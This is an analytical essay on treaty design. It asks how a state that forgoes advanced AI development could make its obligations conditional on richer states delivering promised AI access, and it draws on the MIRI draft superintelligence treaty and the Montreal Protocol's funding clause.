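# Making disadvantaged parties' treaty obligations conditional on advantaged parties' performance

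## The bargain between states that hold a technology and states asked to forgo it

In some treaties, poorer or weaker states agree to limit an activity in return for promises of money, technology or access from richer or stronger states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is based on such a trade. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all. The weaker states in such a bargain usually have to perform first, and they have few ways of making the stronger states perform afterwards. One remedy is to write into the treaty that the weaker states' duties loosen if the stronger states do not deliver.

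An agreement restricting advanced AI would probably run into the same difficulty. Suppose the United States and China, which are far ahead of everyone else, decide that the race to build ever more capable systems is too dangerous, and invite Brazil to join a treaty against it. Brazil agrees not to build large AI systems and opens its data centers to foreign inspectors. In return, the two countries promise Brazil the use of safe, powerful AI once it exists. Brazil has to start complying within months, and inspectors can check that it does. The United States and China don't have to deliver for years, and by then they may have new governments or no further need of Brazil's cooperation. If they break the promise, Brazil will also have lost the engineers and hardware it would have needed to build such systems itself.

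In this kind of bargain, the provider party promises money, technology or access, and the restrained party promises to limit or forgo an activity. The restrained party's promise is valuable to the provider. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, they expect the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. On those figures, the leaders cannot gain much safety unless states that are now well behind also hold back.

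### Treaty terms

A state becomes a party to a treaty by consenting to be bound by it. Signing is usually only the first step, because most important treaties also require ratification, the formal act by which a state confirms its consent, often after a vote in its legislature. The process can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear arsenals in 1991, but it did not enter into force until 1994. Governments then have to change their own law to comply. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances.

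Members of many environmental treaties make decisions at a meeting of the parties, a regular conference where they review how the treaty is working and adopt changes. Arms-control treaties more often have review conferences, which NPT members hold every five years. A compliance procedure sets out what members do when they suspect another member of breaking the rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer, and in serious cases the convention's Executive Council can recommend sanctions and take the matter to the United Nations.

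A state that no longer wants to perform a duty may seek suspension, a temporary release from the duty while the state remains a party. In the example above, Brazil might resume building large AI systems, keep its seat at the meetings, and return to the limit once the promised access arrived. Withdrawal is more drastic. The state leaves the treaty and loses its benefits along with its duties, while the treaty continues for everyone else. The NPT still had 191 members long after North Korea announced that it was leaving. Termination ends the treaty for all parties. In a treaty between two states, withdrawal and termination are nearly the same, as when the United States left its 1987 agreement with Moscow on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

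These differences matter to a restrained party that hasn't received what it was promised. If withdrawal is its only option, it can protest one unfulfilled promise only by giving up the whole bargain, including the parts that still benefit it.

### AI terms

In training, a developer sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and the developer adjusts them automatically by running enormous amounts of data through the model. Training needs computing power, which comes from specialized AI chips working together in data centers. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model of December 2024. Running a finished model to answer users' requests, or inference, also takes chips, though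 far fewer for any one request.

A model's weights are its finished parameters. They are in effect a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run and modify the model without the developer's permission. Some companies publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet.

A provider party that offers access to an AI model through its servers can cut off that access within hours, but nobody can take back the model's weights once another state has copied them. It therefore helps to distinguish an access obligation, a promise to let others use a technology such as AI models or computing power, from a sharing obligation, a promise to hand over money, know-how or the technology itself. Restrained parties have good reason to prefer sharing obligations, but provider parties have equally good reason to refuse to share weights,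 because the recipient could train the model further and develop the capabilities the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Who leads at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker from a research group that collects data on AI development, ranks the United States first and China second, far ahead of all other countries. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every frontier model was American by Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

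Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI varied during 2026. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V4 model and found it about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Three months later Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had overtaken a recent American flagship model in one popular ranking, and suggested that the American lead had collapsed. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. A single ranking is weaker evidence than an index built from many tests, so a lag of some months is the safer estimate. China does have more companies in the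 competition. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

Hardware is distributed more unevenly than models. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, China had 15%, and all other countries together had roughly a tenth, according to Epoch AI's data. Germany, Japan and France, once strong in supercomputing, now have marginal shares. China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Nearly every state depends on a supplier it does not control, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford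 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

China therefore fits neither role well. It would be agreeing to stay behind the United States, but it also has models and chips to offer Brazil.

States without frontier developers are not wholly dependent on other states today, because they can download models with published weights. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of these models have lagged the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, so a provider party that offered access to last year's model would be offering very little. But a treaty that stopped large training runs would also stop the supply of new free models, and a restrained party might rely more on the provider's promise after signing than before.

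No treaty restricts frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The presidents of the United States and China met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to continue a dialogue on AI, but reached no binding agreement (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The following day Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties for later. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) also describes a declaration by more than 20 countries and the European Union in favor of binding government oversight of frontier models. Balakrishnan thought it too late to call for a halt. He said a durable approach must give every state "a meaningful stake", including those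 without the best models or the most money, which is close to an opening demand from the restrained parties.

### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their paper contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. They want to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. They define superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they offer the text as an illustration.

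The central limit is on training. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Parties would also ban or monitor research that makes training more efficient. Medical tools, self-driving cars and similar applications could receive exemptions.

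To check all this, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. (The H100 is a standard AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.) The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

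Only parties could own or operate AI chips in significant numbers. Chip sales between parties would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. States that stayed out could still rent computing power over the internet from data centers inside the coalition, although Scher and colleagues mention cutting off that access and access to AI models if more pressure were needed. Even parties could buy chipmaking machines only with the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might later withdraw.

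The Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto. The two could amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing with each other, and they would not have to adopt amendments that other members recommended.

The proposed agreement would not oblige any state to provide Brazil with AI access or resources in return for joining. The preamble refers to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, in language modeled on the NPT. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure could encourage states to take part, and a hypothetical timetable in an appendix includes pooled resources that would spare nations the cost of a fully independent program. But no article specifies who must provide access, how much, or by when. Under one article, parties "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner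 agrees. The concrete benefit of membership is permission to hold and use chips under supervision. Sales are presumed to go through, but no one is obliged to sell.

Scher and colleagues have a serious answer. They think superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so a restrained party gets the main benefit, its own survival, as soon as the ban takes effect. The ban would also bind the United States and China. A government that shares their estimate of the danger might well sign on those terms. One that puts the danger much lower would see a treaty that let American and Chinese companies keep the large models they had already trained but barred its own developers from training equivalents, perhaps for decades. The paper mentions economic sanctions for such reluctant states, which are also the states that a promise of access would most need to persuade.

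Suppose negotiators added such a promise, and five years later the access had not come. Brazil could raise a concern under the draft's dispute procedure, and the accused state would have five days to explain itself. But if the accused were the United States or China, a ruling against it would seem to need that country's own vote, since the Council acts by consensus. The listed remedies are more monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, and "protective actions", which can extend to sabotage and military strikes. These are all meant to stop dangerous AI development, and none would release Brazil from its own obligations.

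Brazil could also withdraw, on 12 months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. During those months it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them, and after leaving it could still face protective actions if it moved toward superintelligence. The draft has no provision for suspension. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies when such limits should end, but Brazil's complaint would be the narrower one that the provider had not kept its side of the bargain although Brazil had.

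A conditional obligation is a duty whose existence, extent, timing or enforcement depends on another party's performance. It would give Brazil an option between complying silently and leaving the treaty. The Montreal Protocol already has a clause linking developing countries' duties to the money and technology that richer countries promised them. It is harder to say whether a duty of restraint in AI could lawfully lapse in the same way if the promised access did not come.

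## The forms a conditional obligation can take

A treaty clause can make the existence, extent, timing or enforcement of a disadvantaged party's duty depend on the advantaged party's performance. The choice determines how much the duty still restrains the disadvantaged party when the advantaged party provides only part of the promised help.

Game theory gives a reason for wanting such clauses. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the dilemma, but an unconditional one is not. If Brazil promised restraint whatever happened, the United States and China could fail to deliver and still benefit from Brazil's restraint. They would lose that benefit if Brazil had promised restraint only in return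 for delivery.

Lawyers often use "condition" more narrowly. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, from its model principles for commercial contracts, defines a condition as a future uncertain event that starts or ends a duty, such as an antitrust authority's approval of a merger. If a buyer has to pay only once the seller has performed, the seller's performance is not a condition in this sense, because the seller owes it. The distinction would matter to Brazil if the United States and China failed to deliver. Brazil would be freed from its own duty either way, but it would have a legal complaint only if the treaty also made delivery a duty.

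A written condition also changes what counts as a violation. Fitzmaurice's *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties* (1959), written for the United Nations commission that drafted the general rules on treaties, separates such conditions from excuses for non-performance. In his scheme, a condition in the text determines whether a duty exists and how far it goes, so a state that relies on one has not violated the treaty and needs no excuse.

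### One shortfall under five clauses

Suppose Brazil has data centers with 100 units of AI computing power and agrees to shut them all down by January 1, 2032. The United States and China promise Brazil the use of 100 units in their own data centers by the same date, but by then they have provided 60. The treaty has a tolerance threshold of 80 units, so 80 or more counts as delivery in any clause that depends on a yes-or-no judgment of whether they delivered.

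| Clause | Restraint Brazil owes on January 1, 2032 | When Brazil owes the full 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Help first | 0 | Once deliveries reach 80 |
| Proportional | 60 | Once deliveries reach 100 |
| Moving deadline | 0 for now | On a later date, after deliveries reach 80 |
| Enforcement pause | 100, but nobody can enforce it | Already; enforcement returns at 80 |
| Right to suspend | 100 before a finding of failure, 0 after it if Brazil suspends | Until Brazil suspends, and again at 80 |

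Under a help-first clause, Brazil's duty arises only once the providers have delivered. The 60 units they have supplied fall below the threshold, so Brazil can keep all its data centers running. This form protects the restrained party best, since it gives up nothing in advance. The providers get no restraint in return for those units, so they would want protection against a partner that obstructs delivery. Contract law bars a party from relying on a failure it caused in bad faith. In UNIDROIT's example, a company that withholds supplies from its sales agent cannot then end the contract because the agent missed a sales target. By the same reasoning, Brazil could not turn away the technicians who came to connect it and then complain that it had no connection.

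A proportional clause reduces the duty in line with the shortfall:

duty owed = full duty × min(1, delivered ÷ promised)

The term min(1, ...) means the smaller of the two numbers, so the duty cannot exceed its full amount even if providers give more than they promised. Here the result is 100 × min(1, 60 ÷ 100) = 60, so Brazil shuts down 60 units and keeps 40. Similarly, international sales law lets a buyer who keeps defective goods reduce the price in proportion to their lost value. The formula doesn't need a tolerance threshold, but negotiators who wanted to forgive small shortfalls could divide by 80 instead of 100, and Brazil would then have to shut down 75 units.

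*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries write functions of this general kind into their own laws. Each country would set its effort according to what others do. The function could rise in steps or along a slope, as long as it never fell when others did more. One country might offer a billion tons of emission cuts for every two billion tons cut worldwide, up to ten billion a year.

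In these terms, the help-first clause is a function with a single step. Brazil owes nothing when 79 units have been delivered and owes its full obligation at 80, so the parties would have good reason to fight over how to count the 80th unit. Providers who have delivered 30 units gain nothing by increasing that to 60, and once they reach 80 the clause gives them no reason to deliver more. Under the proportional clause, Brazil owes one more unit of restraint for each additional unit delivered. The drawback is that someone must measure deliveries exactly every time, whereas the help-first clause needs only a rough count unless the total is close to 80.

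The measurement also depends on how the parties combine several providers' deliveries. Heitzig and colleagues would let a country tie its commitment to either the average or the minimum of what others do. Suppose the United States and China each promised 50 units, and the United States delivered all of them while China delivered ten. Brazil would owe 60 if its commitment were tied to the average delivery rate of 60%, and 20 if it were tied to the minimum, China's 20%.

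If the providers also made their deliveries proportional to Brazil's restraint, both sides could satisfy their clauses by doing nothing, since zero restraint would match zero access. Heitzig and colleagues would avoid this by binding every country to the largest combination all the offers allow, in this case 100 for 100. They tested the idea in a simple simulated climate game, where learning programs did significantly better than without negotiation but did not settle on the equilibrium the theory predicts. They suspect the learning algorithm was too weak. Governments would at least need to agree on the rule for choosing a combination before anyone acted.

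A proportional clause also works only for duties that can be partly fulfilled. Brazil can shut down 60% of its computing power, but it can't partly comply with a ban on building superintelligence.

With a moving deadline, Brazil's duty stays at 100 units but falls due later. Suppose the treaty took effect five years before the deadline and the providers have delivered 12 units each year. They will reach 80 after another 20 months, and Brazil will have to shut everything down on September 1, 2033. If the deadline can be postponed indefinitely, the clause has the same effect as help first. Negotiators could prevent that by setting a final date when the duty falls due regardless of what the providers have done. Brazil would then bear the whole loss if the help never came.

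An enforcement pause changes neither the duty nor the deadline. Brazil still owes all 100 units of restraint, but other members cannot use the treaty's compliance procedure against it while the shortfall lasts. The Montreal Protocol has such a pause, which runs from a developing country's notice that it cannot comply until the next meeting of the parties (UNEP, *Article 5*). It is hard to say how much restraint Brazil would show in practice. Running the data centers would still violate the treaty, and Brazilian courts might still apply any law passed to implement it. A government that cared about its reputation might shut the data centers down anyway.

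Finally, the treaty could give Brazil a right to suspend after a finding of failure, an authoritative decision that a provider has not done what it promised. Until then Brazil owes the full 100. Deliveries of 60 would support a finding, and Brazil could then restart its data centers until deliveries reached 80. It could also choose not to, because its duty would not end automatically. A stricter version could limit Brazil to restarting 40 units, the size of the shortfall. The main disadvantage for the restrained party is delay. If the decision takes two years, Brazil will have fully restrained itself for that time while receiving 60% of the access. Under UNIDROIT's default rule, a condition takes effect only from the moment the event occurs, so a treaty that followed it would give Brazil nothing back for those years.

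### Provisions that look similar

Some treaty provisions, such as longer grace periods and lower targets, ease the burden on poorer states without depending on anyone's performance. The Montreal Protocol allowed qualifying developing countries to delay their first controls for ten years, and the length of that delay did not depend on whether rich countries paid. Similarly, if Brazil had agreed from the start to shut down only 60 units, it would owe the same amount as under the proportional clause in the example, but it would owe 60 however much the providers delivered.

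A state may be able to withdraw from a treaty when another party fails to perform, but its right to withdraw does not depend on that failure. Finke recommends that members of an AI agreement be able to leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The figure comes from how quickly a company can build a frontier data center, because the worry is that a state outside the agreement might catch up. Brazil could perhaps use such a right after a provider failed to perform, but it would lose the 60 units it already has.

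A voluntary pledge can mention outside help without being a conditional obligation. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country decides what to contribute, and some make their contributions conditional on international support. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, explains that countries must prepare and maintain these contributions and pursue measures at home, but need not achieve them. A country that receives the support and still misses its target has therefore not broken a duty to reach it. The private-law equivalent is a contract under which a sale will take place if the owner decides to sell. UNIDROIT treats the owner as having no obligation, "not even a conditional one".

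In AI policy, a "conditional" commitment usually depends on the level of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let a network of government safety institutes pause AI development if audits found the risks unacceptable. Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training also concern risk, and meeting them would raise the limit for every member at once. Neither proposal would release Brazil from its obligations because a provider had failed to deliver.

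### Fairness and capacity

Two arguments support releasing a restrained party when help does not come. One is that it is unfair to make a party bear the burden of a promise that the other side has not kept. The other is that a state cannot do what it lacks the means to do.

Fitzmaurice included a version of the fairness argument in his proposed rules. One party's failure would justify "equivalent and corresponding" non-performance by another for as long as the failure lasted, which is similar to the proportional clause. Environmental lawyers often use a broader idea of fairness. *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law* (Cullet, 2016) links special treatment for developing countries to concerns about equity between North and South that go back several decades. Those concerns could justify an easier duty for a poor country even if every provider had paid in full, whereas the argument for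 a conditional clause depends on a broken promise.

The capacity argument starts from the claim in *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, published online 2009) that governments seldom set out to violate a treaty. Many lack the money, technical staff or administration to carry out what they signed, especially when the treaty requires them to regulate private companies. The default rules give such a government little relief. Fitzmaurice would have excused non-performance only when performance was literally impossible, not when it was merely difficult or onerous. A poor state that wants more leeway needs the treaty to provide it.

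For many poor states, the fairness and capacity arguments lead to the same result. Suppose a government has agreed to convert 100 refrigerator factories to a chemical that does not damage the ozone layer, and richer states promised to pay for all 100 conversions but have paid for 60. Under the fairness argument, the government owes 60 conversions however much money it has. Under the capacity argument, it also owes any further conversions it can afford, so it owes 60 if it has no money of its own, 85 if it can afford another 25, and all 100 if it can easily pay for the remaining 40.

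They can also diverge the other way. Suppose the richer states pay everything they promised, but conversions cost twice as much as expected, so the government can convert only 50 factories. It can't convert the rest, but it has no claim to release on grounds of fairness, because nobody has broken a promise.

Negotiators therefore have to decide which test a clause applies. The Montreal Protocol combines them. A developing country must have taken "all practicable steps" and still be unable to comply, and inadequate help must be the cause. A government that could pay for its own conversions would not qualify, however little help the providers had given.

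The capacity test would excuse states from very few obligations under an AI treaty. Chayes and Chayes give atmospheric nuclear testing as an example of something any state can refrain from, however poor it is. Brazil could likewise shut down a data center without any foreign computing power. It might need help to find hidden chip clusters, pay inspectors, or replace services that ran on the closed machines, and a treaty could make those tasks conditional on that help on grounds of capacity. Brazil would have to appeal to fairness to make the shutdown itself conditional.

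That argument is strongest between two states. In a treaty with many members, if Brazil restarts its data centers, Argentina also becomes less safe, even though it may have shut down its own and never promised Brazil anything. Fitzmaurice would have allowed a state to withhold performance only from the party that had failed. A government can do that with a tariff by charging one country's goods and not another's, but Brazil cannot keep a data center switched off for Argentina while running it for the United States.

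## The Montreal Protocol's clause and what it did in practice

Under the Montreal Protocol, too, one state's non-performance would affect other states. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays, thin the ozone layer no matter which country releases them. The layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation, and its loss leads to more skin cancer and cataracts around the world.

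Twenty-four nations signed the protocol in 1987, but it disappointed many developing countries, according to *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval 1999). Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person, known as Article 5 parties, could delay their first cuts for ten years. The protocol also called for technical and financial help, but only in general terms, and created no body to collect or distribute money. Malaysia called the treaty "inequitable" and compared it to a trade war. India and China, whose CFC industries had enormous room to grow, did not join. By late May 1990, only 26 of the 130 countries that qualified for Article 5 treatment had joined.

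### The bargain struck in London

That count comes from Rajan (1994), in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with Indian officials. In April 1990 India invited 17 other developing countries, including China, Malaysia and Brazil, to New Delhi to agree on their terms before a meeting of the parties in London that June. They declared their implementation of the protocol "contingent on" unrestricted, non-commercial access to substitute chemicals and technologies. They also wanted richer countries to pay all their incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. For example, if a refrigerator factory would cost $4 million to build with CFCs and $5 million with a substitute, the incremental cost is $1 million.

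Most rich countries accepted a fund fairly quickly, but the United States did not. In May its delegates proposed that the World Bank pay out of money it already had, with nothing extra from donors. The White House had overruled the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, apparently because officials feared that a separate fund for ozone would lead to demands for one for global warming. The administration changed its mind after pressure from other governments, American politicians of both parties, Margaret Thatcher and the companies that made CFCs, which thought the fund a small price for the developing countries' cooperation. In London the American delegates still argued that contributions should be voluntary and that large donors should have more votes. The other states rejected both ideas.

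Technology transfer was harder because private companies owned the technology. Their representatives told delegates that the companies would transfer it only on commercial terms. Rich governments said that their laws did not let them force patent holders to hand over inventions, and that doing so would discourage companies from developing better ones. The New Delhi group had already answered that rich governments intervened in markets whenever they cared enough about the result.

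India, China and Malaysia therefore asked for a clause that made their obligations conditional on the transfer of technology. The developed countries refused, fearing a legal loophole. There would always be some patented process that a developing country had not received, and a government that wanted to keep making CFCs could cite it. The developing countries replied that if rich states could plead that they were unable to deliver the technology, poor states should be able to say the same about complying. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told reporters that India would refuse to sign if the terms put its own manufacturers out of business and left it dependent on substitutes from the North.

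Ministers found a compromise on the last day. A new Article 10A required each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that substitutes and technologies reached developing countries quickly and on fair terms. Under a new paragraph 5 of Article 5, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations, and their implementation of those obligations, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises of money and technology.

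Rajan concludes that the London amendments met most of the developing countries' demands. On technology, those countries got noticeably less than they asked for. "Contingent on" states a legal condition, whereas "will depend upon" could be read as a forecast that factories will not convert without money. Article 10A is also a weak promise. A government that pressed a company to license a patent and was refused could say it had taken every practicable step, even though no technology had arrived. An American government that promised Brazil access to a private company's AI model could say the same if the company refused.

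### From notification to decision

Paragraphs 6 to 9 put paragraph 5 into practice. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the text of the London Amendment, gives the full wording. The government in the earlier example, which agreed to convert 100 refrigerator factories and received money for only 60, could write to the protocol's secretariat at any time about any or all of its obligations to cut the chemicals. It would say that it had taken all practicable steps and failed for lack of money or technology. The secretariat would immediately send copies to the other parties, who would have to consider the matter at their next meeting and decide on "appropriate action".

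Until that meeting, nobody could start the non-compliance procedure against the government, but it would still have to complete all 100 conversions by the original date. Since the parties meet every year, the automatic protection lasts about 12 months at most, and only a few weeks if the government sends its notification a few weeks before a meeting.

The parties could then find more money, extend the pause, or conclude that the government had not really tried. No paragraph defines appropriate action. A meeting probably could not excuse one country from a limit altogether, because the parties normally change the limits through formal amendments and adjustments that apply to whole groups of countries.

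If the parties cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Of the protocol's 198 parties, 147 have Article 5 (developing-country) status, so they could reach two-thirds on their own, but they would also need the votes of more than half of the remaining 50 or so. About 25 rich countries voting together could block any relief, even when the complaint was that rich countries had not paid. In practice the parties avoid voting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) reports that when they struggled to fill a committee that month, a vote would have been the first in the protocol's history.

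A deadlocked meeting would probably favor the donors. The pause runs until the meeting meant to decide on the notification, and the parties can extend it only through a further decision by the same double majority. If they agree on nothing, the natural reading is that the pause ends and enforcement can begin. The government could perhaps send a second notification the next day, since paragraph 6 does not limit how often a country may use it.

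A year's pause in the non-compliance procedure has little value to a government that expects the procedure to bring advice and perhaps an offer of help. The parties adopted the procedure in Copenhagen in 1992 and set up a committee that looks into suspected violations and recommends ways to bring countries back into compliance. Severe penalties have been rare. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder ozone-depleting chemicals that often replaced CFCs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the suspension as a first.

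Paragraph 8 required the parties to review the position of developing countries by 1995, including whether money and technology were reaching them, and to revise their timetable if necessary. In 1992 the parties had brought forward the phase-out of several chemicals, but after the review developing countries kept the slower 1990 timetable with ten years added, as UNEP's current text of Article 5 shows. The 1990 timetable ended CFC use in 2000, so theirs ended it in 2010. The reasons are not stated in the revised article, and it is hard to tell how much late payments influenced the outcome. Still, a scheduled review led to a real difference in what developing countries owed, without any of them having to announce that it was about to miss its obligations.

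### Late money and unspent money

The London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' agreed incremental costs. Rich countries would contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which divides costs between members largely by their ability to pay. The money had to be additional to other aid. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries would decide how to spend it, by a two-thirds vote that included a majority of each group. Either group could therefore block decisions, a power that was new for recipients in an international fund. Donors also had a say over which costs counted, because the fund covered only "agreed" costs.

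The donors promised $160 million for the first three years, starting in January 1991, and another $80 million once more countries joined, particularly India and China, the two largest holdouts. The donors had thus set a condition of their own, and both countries could see how much money depended on their joining.

By October 1994, according to Duval, rich countries had paid in $216 million of the $393 million they had pledged for 1991 to 1994, and the Fund had disbursed $25 million to projects, about 6% of the amount pledged. The official explanations were late contributions and administrative trouble in approving projects, while some suspected that rich countries were not committed. Late contributions cannot fully explain the low disbursements, since the Fund held $191 million that it had received but not disbursed.

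India threatened to leave the protocol unless developed countries honored their commitments to the Fund. A notification under paragraph 6 would have done little for India at that point, because it had no missed target to excuse. Its cuts were still years away because of the ten-year delay, and the parties would measure them against average consumption in 1995 to 1997, a period that had not yet begun. India objected to being asked to prepare for future cuts without the promised money, and the clause has no procedure for a country in that position.

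Donors later paid much of the money missing for 1991 to 1994. The shortfall for those years was $177 million in October 1994, but the Ozone Secretariat's later note, *Annex VIII*, lists only about $47 million as still unpaid. Total arrears for 1991 to 1996 were $151 million, or 22% of what donors had agreed to pay, but more than half of that was for 1996 alone. For the earlier years, donors had paid about 88%.

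Developing countries nevertheless kept linking their performance to the donors'. In 1996 China's environmental agency reported that it was developing a strategy to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, while the country's planners aimed for 30% more refrigerators that used CFCs. The government put the cost of replacing CFCs in refrigerator production at $260 million and said it could not meet its commitments without more funding and technology. At three successive annual meetings in the mid-to-late 1990s, other developing countries said their phase-outs would be late unless donors paid.

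Rich and developing countries have disagreed about whether contributions to the Multilateral Fund are a legal obligation, and the United States has argued that they are not. Duval finds an extremely strong case that they are, based on the contrast within Article 10. The Fund "shall be financed by contributions" from countries without Article 5 status, while contributions from others "shall be encouraged". There would be no reason for the different wording if both were voluntary. The negotiating history also supports this reading, because the United States argued for voluntary contributions in London and lost.

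The other side can point out that Article 10 specifies no amounts. The parties set each budget, and each country's percentage of it, in later decisions. A government might therefore accept a duty to finance the Fund without accepting that it owed a particular amount. At Copenhagen the parties tried to draw up a list of examples of non-compliance that included failure to pay, but they did not adopt it, largely because they could not settle this question.

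A country could invoke paragraph 6 without showing that any donor had violated a duty. The paragraph applies when there is "inadequate implementation" of the promises of finance and technology, and the money could be inadequate even if every donor had paid its assessed share. A claim of breach under the general law of treaties would be harder to make, because it would require a violation.

The latest replenishment shows how difficult it is to judge adequacy. In 2023 the parties agreed on just under $1 billion for three years, the largest sum so far. For 2027 to 2029, the protocol's expert panel first estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion, then lowered the range to $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as reported in allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties settled on $695 million. Only $360 million of that is new money,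 according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier contributions. The total is 41% to 57% of the panel's revised estimate.

Many delegates complained that this did not reflect their growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). In July, donors had argued that the panel based its figures on the most that developing countries were allowed to consume rather than on what they actually consumed, and Australia and the United States had said that the previous replenishment far exceeded the need. The $335 million of unspent money is good evidence that it did. Recent spending supports their view too. The Fund's committee approved projects and activities worth $111 million in July 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*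 (2026). The committee meets about twice a year, so at that rate it would approve some $670 million over three years, close to what the parties agreed. But one meeting is weak evidence, and slow spending can also mean that countries with small administrations struggle to prepare projects.

A developing country that missed a target in 2028 would therefore have trouble with the last step of a paragraph 6 claim, which is showing that inadequate help caused its failure. Donors could reply that the Fund had money available. In 1994, too, the Fund had a surplus while money was short in the recipient countries.

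A large donor could still cause a more obvious failure by ending its contributions. In mid-2025 the Trump administration proposed canceling American funding for the protocol (Schonhardt 2025, *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*). The United States has provided roughly a quarter of the Fund's money since 1991. A quarter of the new contributions for 2027 to 2029 would be $90 million, much less than the Fund carried over from earlier years.

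### What made developing countries comply

It is uncertain whether any country has ever sent a notification under paragraph 6. The best-known protests of the 1990s took other forms, such as India's threat to leave and the speeches at annual meetings. Duval, writing nine years after London, still found it unclear how developing countries could avoid their own non-compliance or make donors pay. A government has reasons to prefer a speech, which can put pressure on donors without the drawbacks of a notification. A government that sends a notification formally admits that it cannot comply, invites other states to check whether it has taken all practicable steps, and leaves the decision to a meeting where the same donors can block relief.

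Developing countries have cut ozone-depleting chemicals faster than they had to. Their latest total for HCFCs is about 64% below the baseline, according to figures in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), while the required cut until the end of 2024 was 35%. The agency is a campaign group that wants faster cuts, so it has little reason to overstate these countries' progress.

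Money is an obvious explanation. The Fund has approved $4.27 billion for more than 10,000 projects, 90% of which are complete. This cost donors little, around $120 million a year between them. Companies in rich countries also profited by selling the replacement chemicals and equipment, which is partly why American manufacturers still support the Fund. A provider is less likely to break its promise when its own industry earns money from keeping it.

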